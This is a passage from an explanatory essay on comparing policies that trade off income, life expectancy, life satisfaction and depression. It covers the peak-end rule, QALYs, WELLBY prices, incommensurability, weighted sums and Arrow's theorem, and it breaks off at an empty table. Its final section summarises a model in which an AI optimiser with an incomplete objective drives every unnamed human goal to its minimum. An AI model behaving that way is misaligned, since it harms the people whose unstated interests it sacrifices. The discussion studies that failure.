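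The choice depended on how much the warming helped. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point meter, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 divided almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. That result alone could be due to chance, but across both experiments 46 of 69 people chose the long trial, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

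Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by the peak-end rule. People judge an unpleasant episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its last, and mostly ignore how long it lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect. In an earlier experiment, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less bad than 2, 5, 8, although the longer series only added five minutes of discomfort. The peak-end average is 8 for the shorter series and 6 for the longer one. Among colonoscopy patients, whose procedures lasted 4 to 69 minutes, length had no significant effect on how bad they later said the procedure was.

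The peak-end rule is well supported, at least in some settings. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies and found a large effect, stronger than the effect of duration. Evidence from daily life is more mixed. Scharbert (2025) cites studies that found an effect of only the peak or only the end, and others that found neither after accounting for people's average feelings.

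### How people rate whole lives

Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi (2001) extended this research to entire lives in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*. In one test, described in LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, people read about an invented woman called Jen, who never married or had children. She was extremely happy until she died instantly and painlessly in a car crash, at 30 in some versions and 60 in others. Other versions added five years to her life that were pleasant but less happy than the earlier ones.

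People rated Jen's life the same whether she died at 30 or 60. If her happy years were at 9 and the neutral point was 2, the extra 30 years would have doubled her lifetime total from 210 WELLBYs to 420. Five more years at 7 would have added 25, but people rated her life as worse when it included such years. Diener and colleagues called this the James Dean effect, after the actor who died at 24. They also found the reverse, which they named after the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn. People rated a terrible life as more desirable when it was extended by years that were bad, but less bad than the earlier ones. Both effects were weaker when the milder years came in the middle of the life.

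Paul Rozin and Jennifer Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, found that events after a person's death changed how people rated that person's life, much as endings do. This is hard to explain if the raters were only adding up how the person felt.

### Are these judgements mistakes?

In the cold-water experiment, the students who chose to repeat the long trial were almost certainly making a mistake. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) regard it as close to a principle of logic that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse. Most of the students also wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone who chose it would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds to stay in for another 30. Nothing the students said suggested that they were accepting more pain in exchange for a better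 memory.

Patients who remember a procedure as less unpleasant may be more willing to come back for treatment they need. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, considers whether doctors should therefore prolong pain so that it ends more gently. Kahneman and colleagues point out that patients would probably refuse if they heard the plan in advance, but would probably prefer the longer procedure after going through both. Asking patients what they want therefore doesn't settle whether doctors should prolong the pain.

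The towel test also applies to Jen. If someone had offered her five extra pleasant years just before the crash, it's hard to believe she should have refused because they would lower her average. The people who rated her life may not have thought she should refuse either. They may have taken a question about how good her life was to be about its typical quality, just as someone might call a short film as good as a long one. Treating death at 30 and at 60 as equal also conflicts with the common view that dying young is worse. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that length has no value.

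Velleman's cases pass the test more easily. A person can know exactly how long both marriages lasted and how each year felt, and still wish the first had worked out. But the experiments don't support his view directly, because Jen's last five years didn't redeem or ruin anything that came before.

To find out whether people care about the shape of their lives, a planner could show them both lives side by side, with the length and quality of every period, and ask which they would choose. If the planner relied on separate ratings like Jen's instead, moving from C's 72 years to B's 88 might appear to bring no benefit.

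## Putting income, health and happiness into one unit

Health economists measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), often by asking people to compare lives of different length and quality. Other economists convert health and length of life into money, based on how much money people accept for taking risks or would give up to be well. Wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs) are based on life satisfaction scores. A planner who adopts any of these units also adopts its exchange rates between the goals.

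### Years in full health

One QALY is a year in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY, and being dead counts as 0. Researchers usually find the fraction by one of two methods.

In a time trade-off, people choose between ten years with a health problem and a shorter time in full health. Someone who thinks six healthy years are as good as the ten gives the problem a weight of 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. In a standard gamble, people choose between living with the problem and a treatment that will either cure them or kill them at once. If the most they would accept is a 20% risk of death, the weight is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

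The methods can give different weights for the same problem. People who dislike gambling refuse even small risks of death, which raises the weight. In a time trade-off, the weight is lower for people who care little about the distant future, because they readily give up years at the end.

Health services usually take their weights from the general public, not from patients. The EQ-5D, a widely used questionnaire, describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the version with three levels for each, it can describe 243 states. People value some of these states, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate values for the rest.

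In the invented example, if a year with depression has a weight of 0.8 and nobody has any other health problem, an average life contains about 86.9 QALYs under B, 79.5 under D, 78.7 under A and 71.0 under C. D's much lower depression rate is worth only 0.8 QALYs more than A's. Income and satisfaction count only through their effect on health.

To decide how much to spend on health, a government must also set an exchange rate between QALYs and money. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. For decisions from April 2026, its standard limit is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The Treasury's value is much higher, at about £70,000 in 2019 prices. It is an estimate of what the public would pay for a year of health, whereas NICE has to consider what else the health service could do with the money.

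### Health states rated worse than death

Some people would rather die at once than live for ten years in certain states of health. Researchers can value such a state by asking people to choose between ten healthy years followed by ten years in that state, and a shorter healthy life. Someone who finds eight healthy years as good as the twenty-year life would give up two healthy years to avoid the ten years in that state, so its weight is −2 ÷ 10, or −0.2.

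Schneider (2020), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects to using negative weights to value longer life. He imagines Alice, whose health has a weight of −0.1. A free treatment would let her live ten years longer without changing her health. She may want it badly, but the treatment counts as a loss of one QALY, so an economic evaluation would recommend against it.

Negative weights also affect patients whose own weights are positive. Suppose Alice, Bob and Claire have the same disease, with weights of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their average is 0.167, so at £20,000 per QALY the health service would pay up to £3,333 for each year of life the treatment adds. If Alice's weight counted as 0, the average would be 0.2 and the limit £4,000. If the treatment cost between £3,333 and £4,000 per year of life added, all three would go without it because Alice's weight is negative.

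In the older set of UK weights, 84 of the 243 states are worse than death. Schneider estimates that about 5% of adults in England live in one of them. The number of such states depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how they ask. Japan's weights have 6 and Singapore's have 144. When Kristina Burström and colleagues asked about 45,000 Swedes to value their own current health, none of the resulting weights was negative. The lowest was 0.34, compared with −0.594 in the UK set.

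The UK figures may soon be out of date. *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK* (Walker, 2026) reports that researchers published new weights in March 2026 and that NICE plans to adopt them. The new weights could change how many health states fall below zero, but the objection would still apply if any remained there.

Schneider's strongest argument is that patients can usually refuse treatment. If Alice accepts it, she presumably thinks her life is worth continuing, and people who have only imagined her condition have little basis for overruling her. The argument is weaker for infants and unconscious patients, who can't choose. Someone else must judge whether a longer life would be good for them, and it may not be.

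He doesn't want to abolish negative weights altogether, because they show how much patients gain when a treatment relieves terrible suffering. Instead, he discusses three ways to value extra years:

- Count extra years in such a state as 0. Alice's treatment is then no longer a loss, but ten extra years are worth no more than one, and relieving some of her pain during those years may add nothing.
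- Count every extra year as 1, whatever the person's health. A year in agony then counts as much as a year in full health.
- Count every extra year as 1, and add any improvement in health during it. Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed this in 2020. It rewards both longer life and better health, but it no longer follows the trade-offs that people made in the surveys.

A planner who uses WELLBYs faces the same objection, because people below the neutral point also lose by living longer.

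### What people accept for taking risks

Economists can estimate a money value of life from wages. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $600 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their yearly risk of death. Each year, together they receive an extra $6 million, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call the $6 million the value of a statistical life.

The $6 million figure values small changes in risk, and none of the workers agreed to die for that sum. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, explains that its own version of the figure also values small changes in risk and is not for use in rescues. The number also depends on who takes dangerous jobs. Some workers may not know the risk or may have no safer job available, and others may mind danger less than most people do.

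Poor people usually accept less money for the same risk because they need it more. If a government used each group's own figure, it would spend more on protecting the rich. The UK uses one average for everyone. For income, the Green Book recommends presenting results with and without extra weight for poorer groups. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. An extra pound for people on half the median income counts about 2.5 times as much as one for people on the median.

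### Equivalent income

Marc Fleurbaey and other economists have developed a measure called equivalent income. It is the income that, combined with good health, a person would consider as good as their actual income and health. If someone with chronic pain earns $40,000 and would give up to $12,000 a year to be free of it, their equivalent income is $28,000.

The method avoids the problem of people using satisfaction scales differently, because it doesn't rely on satisfaction ratings. It also lets each person decide how much health matters. But people may not know what they would pay to be well, particularly if they have been ill all their lives.

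A planner also has to decide how to combine different people's equivalent incomes. Even if people with depression would give up everything they earn to be rid of it, the average under A would be 92% of $60,000, or $55,200, while under D it can't exceed $40,000. The average therefore favours A however bad depression is, because people can't give up more than they have. Fleurbaey would give priority to people with low equivalent incomes, which could reverse this result.

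### Longer lives and world inequality

In *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality* (2005), Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares asked whether poor countries had been catching up with rich ones once longer lives were included. They treated the value of a life as the value of a year at a given income, u(y), multiplied by the expected number of years, A, with later years discounted. They then calculated how much extra income, w, would make up for going back to the death rates of 1960:

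- u(y + w) × A in 1960 = u(y) × A in 2000
- u(y) = 5 × y^0.2 − 16.2

The numbers in the second line are chosen to match American estimates of how much money people accept for taking risks. Without discounting, an income of $2,000 a year with a life expectancy of 65 is as good as about $3,040 a year with a life expectancy of 50, so the 15 extra years are worth about $1,040 a year.

Becker and colleagues applied the method to 96 countries between 1960 and 2000. In the half that were poorer in 1960, income including the value of longer life grew by 4.1% a year, of which 1.7 points came from longer life. In the richer half it grew by 2.6%, with 0.4 points from longer life. Without these gains, the rates would have been 2.4% and 2.2%, so most of the catching up came from longer lives.

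The formula also has a neutral point at an income of about $353 a year, where u(y) is zero. Below that, a longer life counts as a loss. This figure comes from extending a curve fitted to American choices down to incomes that hardly any American has, not from a survey of very poor people. The calculation also uses average income, so it can't show inequality within countries.

### Consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality

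Charles Jones and Peter Klenow included more aspects of life in *Beyond GDP?* (2016). They imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. They then ask what share of American consumption, λ, would make a random life in the United States equally good. In a simplified form, the answer is:

log λ = u × (e − e_US) ÷ e_US + log(c ÷ c_US) + (v − v_US) − ½(σ² − σ_US²)

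- e is life expectancy and c is average consumption.
- u is the value of a year of life in the country. At American levels of consumption it is about 5, so living 1% longer is worth about as much as consuming 5% more.
- v is the value of leisure.
- σ measures how unequal consumption is. Inequality lowers λ because an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one.

France's GDP per person was about 67% of the American level, but its λ was about 92%. French people consumed less than Americans but lived longer, worked fewer hours and had less inequality. South Africa's λ was about 7%, lower than its GDP figure of about 16%, largely because of early deaths and inequality. Across countries, mortality was the most important of the factors that λ adds.

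The formula can also compare the invented policies, with A as the baseline instead of the United States. If people consume all their income, a year at $40,000 is worth 5, and leisure and inequality are the same under every policy, then life under B is as good as life under A would be with 10% more consumption. Life under D is as good as life under A would be with 67% of its consumption, and for C the figure is 40%. C comes last because the formula has no term for satisfaction. It has no term for depression either, so D's lower level of depression doesn't raise its score.

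### The Treasury's price for a WELLBY

The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. A programme that raised someone's satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years would be worth £2,600 a year. The 2026 Green Book still refers readers to this guidance for the value. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asked the Chancellor in June 2026 whether she planned to update it. She cited the 2021 version and didn't announce a new one.

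The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) explains where the £13,000 comes from. It is the midpoint of two rounded estimates:

- The lower estimate starts from the Treasury's value for a QALY, £70,158. The paper assumes that people in good health rate their lives 8 and that a life at 1 is as bad as death. A QALY is then worth seven WELLBYs, and a WELLBY is worth £70,158 ÷ 7, or £10,023.
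- The higher estimate comes from an experiment in which 282 people in the UK made hypothetical choices that involved income and life satisfaction. Their choices implied that satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of income. At average earnings of £30,673, a WELLBY is worth £30,673 ÷ 1.96, or about £15,600.

The neutral point therefore affects the price even for policies that don't save lives. If the neutral point were 2 instead of 1, the lower estimate would be about £11,700, and if it were 5, the estimate would be about £23,400.

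The effect of income on satisfaction matters even more. A figure of 1.96 means that doubling someone's income raises their satisfaction by about 1.4 points, whereas studies of households find about 0.3. At 0.3 points per doubling, raising satisfaction by one point for a year would take about £71,000 of extra income. That is more than five times the Treasury's value for a WELLBY and slightly more than its value for a year in full health.

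The paper rejects low estimates of the income effect partly for this reason. It also argues that lottery studies, which provide some of the best evidence, measure the effect of gains, while people feel losses more strongly. It adds that cost-benefit analysis requires an estimate of what people would pay now, not of how a windfall affects them years later.

These are reasonable arguments for keeping official prices consistent with one another. But the higher estimate then reflects how much people think money matters, and they may overestimate this. If so, they would pay too little for other things that would make them more satisfied, and the Treasury's price would undervalue those things too.

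The Treasury gives every WELLBY the same value, whatever the person's income or starting point. This assumes that a rise from 3 to 4 is as good as one from 7 to 8. The briefing *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (The Unjournal, 2026) calls this a key contested assumption, because the size of the steps between people's answers can't be inferred from their order. If true welfare were the square of the reported score, a rise from 2 to 4 would add 12 units and a rise from 8 to 9 would add 17, even though the first counts as twice as many WELLBYs.

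### Converting income into years of life

If each doubling of income adds 0.3 points of satisfaction, policy A's income of $60,000 instead of $40,000 adds about 0.18 points, or 14 WELLBYs over 80 years. For someone with a satisfaction of 7.0, an extra year of life is worth 5 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 2, so the higher income is worth 14 ÷ 5, or 2.8 years. If the neutral point is 5, an extra year is worth 2 WELLBYs, and the higher income is worth 7 years.

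That calculation uses the disputed household estimate. If growth has no lasting effect on happiness, the extra income is worth no years. The table also shows the same conversion using other methods, without discounting.

| Method | Years of life worth as much as A's extra income |
|---|---|
| WELLBYs, if growth has no lasting effect | 0 |
| WELLBYs, 0.3 points per doubling, neutral point 2 | 2.8 |
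| Jones and Klenow's formula | 6.5 |
| WELLBYs, 0.3 points per doubling, neutral point 5 | 7 |
| WELLBYs, 1.4 points per doubling, neutral point 1 | 10.6 |
| Becker and colleagues' formula | 11.1 |

B offers eight more years of life than A. If only income and length of life mattered, B would rank higher under the first four methods and A under the last two. Jones and Klenow's formula gives a lower figure than Becker and colleagues' mainly because a year of life is worth about five times yearly consumption in the first formula and about three times yearly income in the second.

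Discounting can reverse the result. If a planner using Becker and colleagues' formula discounts future years at 3% from birth, a year at age 80 counts less than a tenth as much as the first year. Even living forever on $40,000 a year would be worth less than living 80 years on $60,000.

### Counting the same benefit twice

When everything is measured in one unit, it is easy to count a benefit twice. Suppose a planner compares A with C, ignoring length of life, and values a point of satisfaction at $17,000 a year, roughly the Treasury's value in dollars. A offers $20,000 more income, while C offers 0.6 more points of satisfaction, worth $10,200, so A appears better by $9,800.

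If material comfort matters only because it makes people happier, treating income as a separate goal counts it twice, because A's average satisfaction of 7.0 already includes any effect of its higher income. The planner should compare only the satisfaction scores, and C's is 0.6 points higher.

A planner who thinks income also matters in other ways can count both income and satisfaction, but must first remove the effect of income from the satisfaction scores. Without the 0.18 points that its extra income provides, A would score 6.82. C's lead in satisfaction would then be 0.78 points, worth about $13,300, and A would win overall by about $6,700. The choice between A and C therefore depends on whether income is good for anything besides satisfaction, which is a question of welfare theory and cannot be settled with prices.

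The Treasury's guidance uses the same method for jobs. In its example, a young person who finds work gains £10,456 a year in income after losing benefits, before any extra weighting for low income. Having a job also raises life satisfaction by 0.46 points, worth £5,980. The Treasury adds the two amounts because the studies behind the 0.46 compare people with the same income, so that figure excludes the benefit of the wage.

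Health needs similar care because people who feel healthier also tend to rate their lives higher, so the guidance warns against counting both the QALYs and the WELLBYs from the same health improvement. Depression could be counted three times, through the EQ-5D, life satisfaction and a separate goal for the depression rate.

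## Choosing when the goals share no common scale

QALYs, money and WELLBYs all come with exchange rates between goals, but a planner may find none of those rates convincing. It may then be unclear whether one life is better than another, and any rule for choosing between policies still needs a basis for its weights or priorities.

### Lives that are neither better nor equal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* introduces the problem with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. Yet the legal career with an extra $1,000 a year still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the two don't seem equal either.

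Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. It runs as follows for any two lives, X and Y, where X+ is a slightly improved version of X:

1. X is neither better nor worse than Y.
2. X+ is better than X.
3. X+ is not better than Y.
4. So X and Y are not equally good, because X+ would then be better than Y.

Someone might be unable to say whether a long life under policy B is better or worse than a shorter, more satisfied one under policy C. If so, an extra $100 a year under C probably won't help them decide.

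Philosophers often call such options incommensurable, though they use the word in several senses. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves it for values that have no common unit, and points out that people can sometimes rank things without one. For example, the planner could reject policy E without a common unit because D dominated it. The small-improvement argument is a more serious problem because it concerns the ranking itself. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, notes that numbers can't represent how incommensurable options compare, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If B and C are incommensurable, no objective function can correctly represent how they compare.

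### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

One reply is that X is better, Y is better, or they are equal, but nobody knows which. Chang answers with an example. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better. A more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. The person seems unlikely to be missing any fact about their own taste. Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades before the person tastes the tea, so Chang suggests comparing two dresses seen side by side.

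Defenders of the ignorance view could accept this about tastes but deny it about lives. Chang's more general argument starts from the premise that one dollar can't turn a life that is worse than life Y into one that is better than Y. Adding enough money to another life, X, makes it better than Y, and taking enough away makes it worse, so some version in between must be neither better nor worse. If that version were exactly as good as Y, 50 cents more would make it better than Y and 50 cents less would make it worse. One dollar would then turn a worse life into a better one, which the premise rules out.

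A defender can reply that one dollar sometimes does make the difference, just as one vote can decide an election, and that this seems absurd only because nobody can tell which dollar it is. Ignorance also explains the planner's case better than the tea drinker's, because a planner comparing B with C doesn't know how the extra years would feel or what the people living them would care about.

John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. In a borderline case, it is neither true nor false that one life is better than another. Slightly improving one of the lives may not make it better than the other, just as one more hair may not settle whether a man is bald.

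Broome's best-known argument for this depends on what he calls the collapsing principle, which *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (2018) states for all comparisons. Applied to lives, it says that if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. Suppose some lives were incommensurable with Y, and the boundary between them and the lives better than Y were vague. For a life on that boundary, it would be false that Y is better, and neither true nor false that the life is better than Y. By the principle, the life would then be better than Y, so the boundary couldn't be vague. Broome concludes that where there is vagueness, there can be no other kind of incommensurability.

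The collapsing principle is controversial. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* argues that it leads to a contradiction if there are any borderline cases and is empty if there are none. Rabinowicz offers a model in which vagueness and incommensurability exist together. But the vagueness view can be held without the principle. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the view by arguing that it explains most of what is puzzling about these cases. Broome's *Incommensurateness is vagueness* offers two arguments for it but admits that neither is conclusive.

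Chang thinks two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi, each slightly less gifted in one respect than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She argues that a small change in one respect can't make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Applying this at each step back up the series, she concludes that Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo.

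This resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough of them does. Chang replies that being a heap is a matter of degree while being comparable is not, but she concedes that this reply may not be decisive.

She also restricts the argument to cases in which strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a planner refuses to trade one person's welfare against another's and compares two outcomes for two people, (10, 9) and (9, 10). Neither dominates, so the planner can't rank them. Raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 gives (10, 10), which dominates (10, 9), so here a small change does make the outcomes comparable. Someone who thinks years of life can't be balanced against satisfaction at all therefore has no reason to call B and C on a par.

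Parity might also block the argument for choosing the oyster's life over Haydn's. If one of the ever-longer lives in that series is only on a par with the life before it, "better than" can be transitive without the oyster's life being better than Haydn's. This works only if the two neighbouring lives stay on a par however long the second becomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang finds this implausible for most things, since a large enough salary can make one career better than another, but possible in a similar series about populations.

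### Choosing without a complete ranking

A planner who can't say which policy is best may still justify a choice. Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which means choosing one that is not worse than any other. If A, B, C and D are incommensurable, none of them is optimal, but the planner may choose any of them.

This permission can leave a country worse off when choices are repeated. A government could replace B with a slightly worse version of C, then replace that with a slightly worse version of B. Neither switch is to a worse policy than the one it replaces, yet the country ends up with a worse version of B than it started with. Broome answers that a government that chose B over C also chose B over anything worse than C, so it shouldn't make the first switch unless it repudiates that decision. A government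 could follow this advice by recording the options it has rejected.

Caspar Hare raises a harder puzzle involving uncertainty. Suppose a planner must choose between two programmes whose results depend on a coin toss. Programme 1 leads to B on heads and C on tails, with an extra $100 a year for everyone either way. Programme 2 leads to C on heads and B on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, programme 1's result is not better than programme 2's, because the extra $100 doesn't settle the comparison between B and C. But programme 1 offers the same chances of B and C as programme 2, with $100 added. Hare thinks the planner should choose programme 1, but philosophers still disagree.

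### Weighted sums

Most practical rules start by removing dominated options. If higher numbers are always better, option y dominates option x when yⱼ ≥ xⱼ for every goal j and yⱼ > xⱼ for at least one. None of the four policies is dominated, so all four remain.

The commonest next step is to put each goal on a scale from 0 for the worst available policy to 1 for the best, and add up the results with weights:

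- scaled score: sⱼ = (xⱼ − worstⱼ) ÷ (bestⱼ − worstⱼ)
- total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, use a weighted sum of six kinds of wellbeing in their proposal for judging AI systems. For the invented policies, the scaled scores and totals are:

| Policy | Income | Life expectancy | Satisfaction | Low depression | Total, equal weights | Total, depression counted twice |
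|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | **1.95** | 1.95 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 1 | 1.77 | **2.77** |

Equal weights still involve a value judgement. They treat $20,000 of income, 16 years of life, 1.1 points of satisfaction and a 5-percentage-point fall in depression as equally valuable, only because those are the gaps between the best and worst policies on the list. Doubling the weight on depression makes $20,000 worth a fall of 2.5 percentage points instead.

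Suppose someone proposes policy F, with an income of $50,000, a life expectancy of 79, satisfaction of 6.9 and a depression rate of 30%. Nobody would choose F, because A is better on every goal. But adding F extends the depression scale from 3–8% to 3–30%, so A's 8% scores 0.81 instead of 0. With depression still counted twice, A now scores 3.58, B 2.78 and D 2.77, so D drops from first place to third even though D itself hasn't changed.

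With the same weights, $20,000 is now worth 13.5 percentage points of depression. To keep the old exchange rate, the planner would have to raise the weight on depression from 2 to 10.8.

Removing dominated options first wouldn't solve the problem. It would eliminate F, but if F offered 81 years of life, no policy would dominate it and A would still overtake D. A better remedy is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, as the United Nations does for its Human Development Index, where the life expectancy scale runs from 20 to 85 years whatever countries achieve. Fixed end points keep the exchange rates stable, though someone still has to choose them, as with the weights.

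### Compromises that no weights can select

Some undominated options never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the planner cares only about life expectancy and satisfaction. B then scores 1 on life expectancy and 0 on satisfaction, C scores 0 and 1, and A scores 0.5 and 0.45. Neither B nor C dominates A. If life expectancy has weight w and satisfaction has weight 1 − w, B's total is w and C's is 1 − w, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more. A's total is below 0.5 unless w is 1, when B's total is 1, so A never has the highest total.

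On a graph with one goal on each axis, A lies just inside the straight line from B to C. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the top right, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches a point. The ruler can touch B or C but never A, which sits in a dent between them. Mathematicians call a set with such a dent non-convex. If A's satisfaction were above 7.05, the average of B's and C's, A would lie outside the line and some weights would select it.

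As the weights change, the planner therefore switches from B to C without ever choosing the compromise. The WELLBY formula can select A at some neutral points, because it multiplies satisfaction by length of life instead of adding them.

A defender of weighted sums can reply that a country could adopt B in one half and C in the other. With equal populations, the averages would be 80 years and 7.05 points, which is better than A. If such mixtures are possible, they fill the dent. But people in one half would live 16 years longer than people in the other, and many policies can't differ between regions.

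### Geometric means

A geometric mean makes it harder for one high score to compensate for a low one. With four goals, it is:

- G = (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄)^(1/4)

Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on two goals have the same ordinary average as scores of 0.5 and 0.5, but their geometric mean is lower, at 0.3 rather than 0.5. Ruan and colleagues describe a benchmark for AI models that uses a geometric mean for this reason. In the two-goal example above, A has a geometric mean of 0.48 while B and C have 0, so A, the compromise, ranks first.

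With all four goals, however, every policy scores 0, because A is the worst on depression and B, C and D share the lowest income. A geometric mean depends on ratios, so it needs scales with a meaningful zero. Chang gives the example that a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick, but 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F.

If each goal has a meaningful zero, the choice of unit no longer matters. Changing dollars to pounds multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Income and length of life have an obvious zero, but life satisfaction has one only if the planner decides which score counts as neutral.

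Depression is less straightforward because the ranking depends on how the planner measures it. If the planner multiplies income, life expectancy and satisfaction by the share of people without depression (92% under A and 97% under D), A comes first. If the planner multiplies them by the number of people for each case of depression (12.5 under A and about 33 under D), D comes first. Both measures contain the same information and have a zero, but D's advantage over A is about 5% on the first and 167% on the second.

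### Priorities and minimum standards

Planners who distrust weights can rank the goals instead. Under lexical priority, one policy is better than another if it does better on the most important goal, and the next goal matters only if the two tie on the first.

This rule doesn't require exchange rates between goals, but it implies an infinite one. If depression comes first, reducing it from 3% to 2.99% would justify cutting income to $5,000 and life expectancy to 40. The other goals would almost never matter, since precise measurements rarely tie. Even human life doesn't seem to have this kind of priority over lesser goods. Chang imagines an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Few people would say the doctor undervalues life.

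A more moderate view gives a goal priority only up to a minimum standard. The planner removes every policy that falls below the standard and applies another rule to the rest. Under a 5% cap on depression, for example, D is still the only policy left after someone proposes F.

Under a cap, small differences at the limit decide the choice, while large ones elsewhere have no effect. On the original scales with equal weights, the planner would choose A under a cap of 8% and D under a cap of 7.9%. A cap of 2% would rule out every policy, so the planner would also need a rule for that case.

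Ruan and colleagues combine several of these rules. They propose that a project should raise total flourishing, keep each kind of wellbeing above a minimum, and avoid unacceptable losses to any affected group, and that its success should not depend too much on the weights. The last test can expose a fragile result, but it wouldn't help to choose among the four invented policies, because each wins if its best goal has enough weight.

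### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The same mathematics applies if goals take the place of voters. Suppose the planner knows only how each goal ranks the policies, and wants a rule with these properties:

- It produces a complete and transitive overall ranking, whatever the separate rankings are.
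- If every goal ranks x above y, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of x and y depends only on how the goals rank those two, not on other options.
- No single goal always gets its way.

With at least three options and two or more goals, no rule has all four properties. Ordinary rules fail on the invented policies. One such rule compares policies in pairs and ranks higher the one that does better on more goals. Under this rule, A beats D by two goals to one, with a tie on life expectancy, and D beats B by two to one, with a tie on income. A should therefore beat B, but they tie at two goals each.

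Awarding points for places gives a transitive ranking but breaks the third condition. If first place on each goal earns 3 points, second place earns 2 and so on, with tied policies splitting the points for their places equally, A and D both score 6.5. Adding F raises first place to 4 points and puts A ahead of D by 10.5 to 8.5, although the order of A and D on each goal is unchanged.

A rule based on rankings treats B's lead over C in length of life the same whether it is 16 years or 16 minutes. Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if the planner knows how large the differences are within each goal, as long as the zero and unit of each scale are arbitrary and the units of different goals can't be compared. The rescaled weighted sum uses the sizes of these differences, and it breaks the same condition when F changes the order of A and D.

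Someone who denies that the goals share a scale therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Lexical priority violates the last condition, because the first goal always overrides the others. Choosing only by dominance does not produce a complete ranking, since it leaves A, B, C and D unranked.

A defender of a single scale can keep all four conditions by rejecting the assumption that the goals' units can't be compared. Hedonists reject it because they think the goals matter only through pleasure, which has one unit. Others may accept several goods and still think that people can judge roughly how much of one is worth how much of another. Both groups must also reject a premise of the small-improvement argument, perhaps by saying that X was slightly better or worse than Y. The theorem doesn't help them find the right exchange rates, but it doesn't count against fixed rates either. If $20,000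 of income is always worth 2.5 percentage points of depression, and the rates for the other goals are fixed too, D stays ahead of A whether or not anyone proposes F.

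## What an AI optimiser does with an incomplete welfare measure

Fixed exchange rates keep a ranking stable, but they cover only the goals on the planner's list. A planner who forgets a goal can do only limited harm when choosing among four policies. An AI system that can search millions of policies, or invent new ones, has far more ways to sacrifice whatever its objective function leaves out.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares optimising an incomplete objective to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too. The paper uses a mathematical model to find out when such an objective does serious harm.

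### Why the unnamed goals lose out

In the model, a human relies on a robot (their word for any AI system) to change the world. The main assumptions are:

- The human cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- All the attributes draw on limited resources, so lowering one makes room to raise another.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- The objective function names only some of the attributes.
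- The robot keeps going until it has raised the objective as far as possible.

Their first result is that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its minimum. If an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could improve the objective by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a named one, so the state wouldn't be final.

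Suppose comfort, x, and health, y, share 100 units of resources, so x + y = 100. Welfare is ln x + ln y, so halving either attribute always does the same amount of harm. The objective includes only comfort, which starts at 20.

| Comfort | Health | Welfare |
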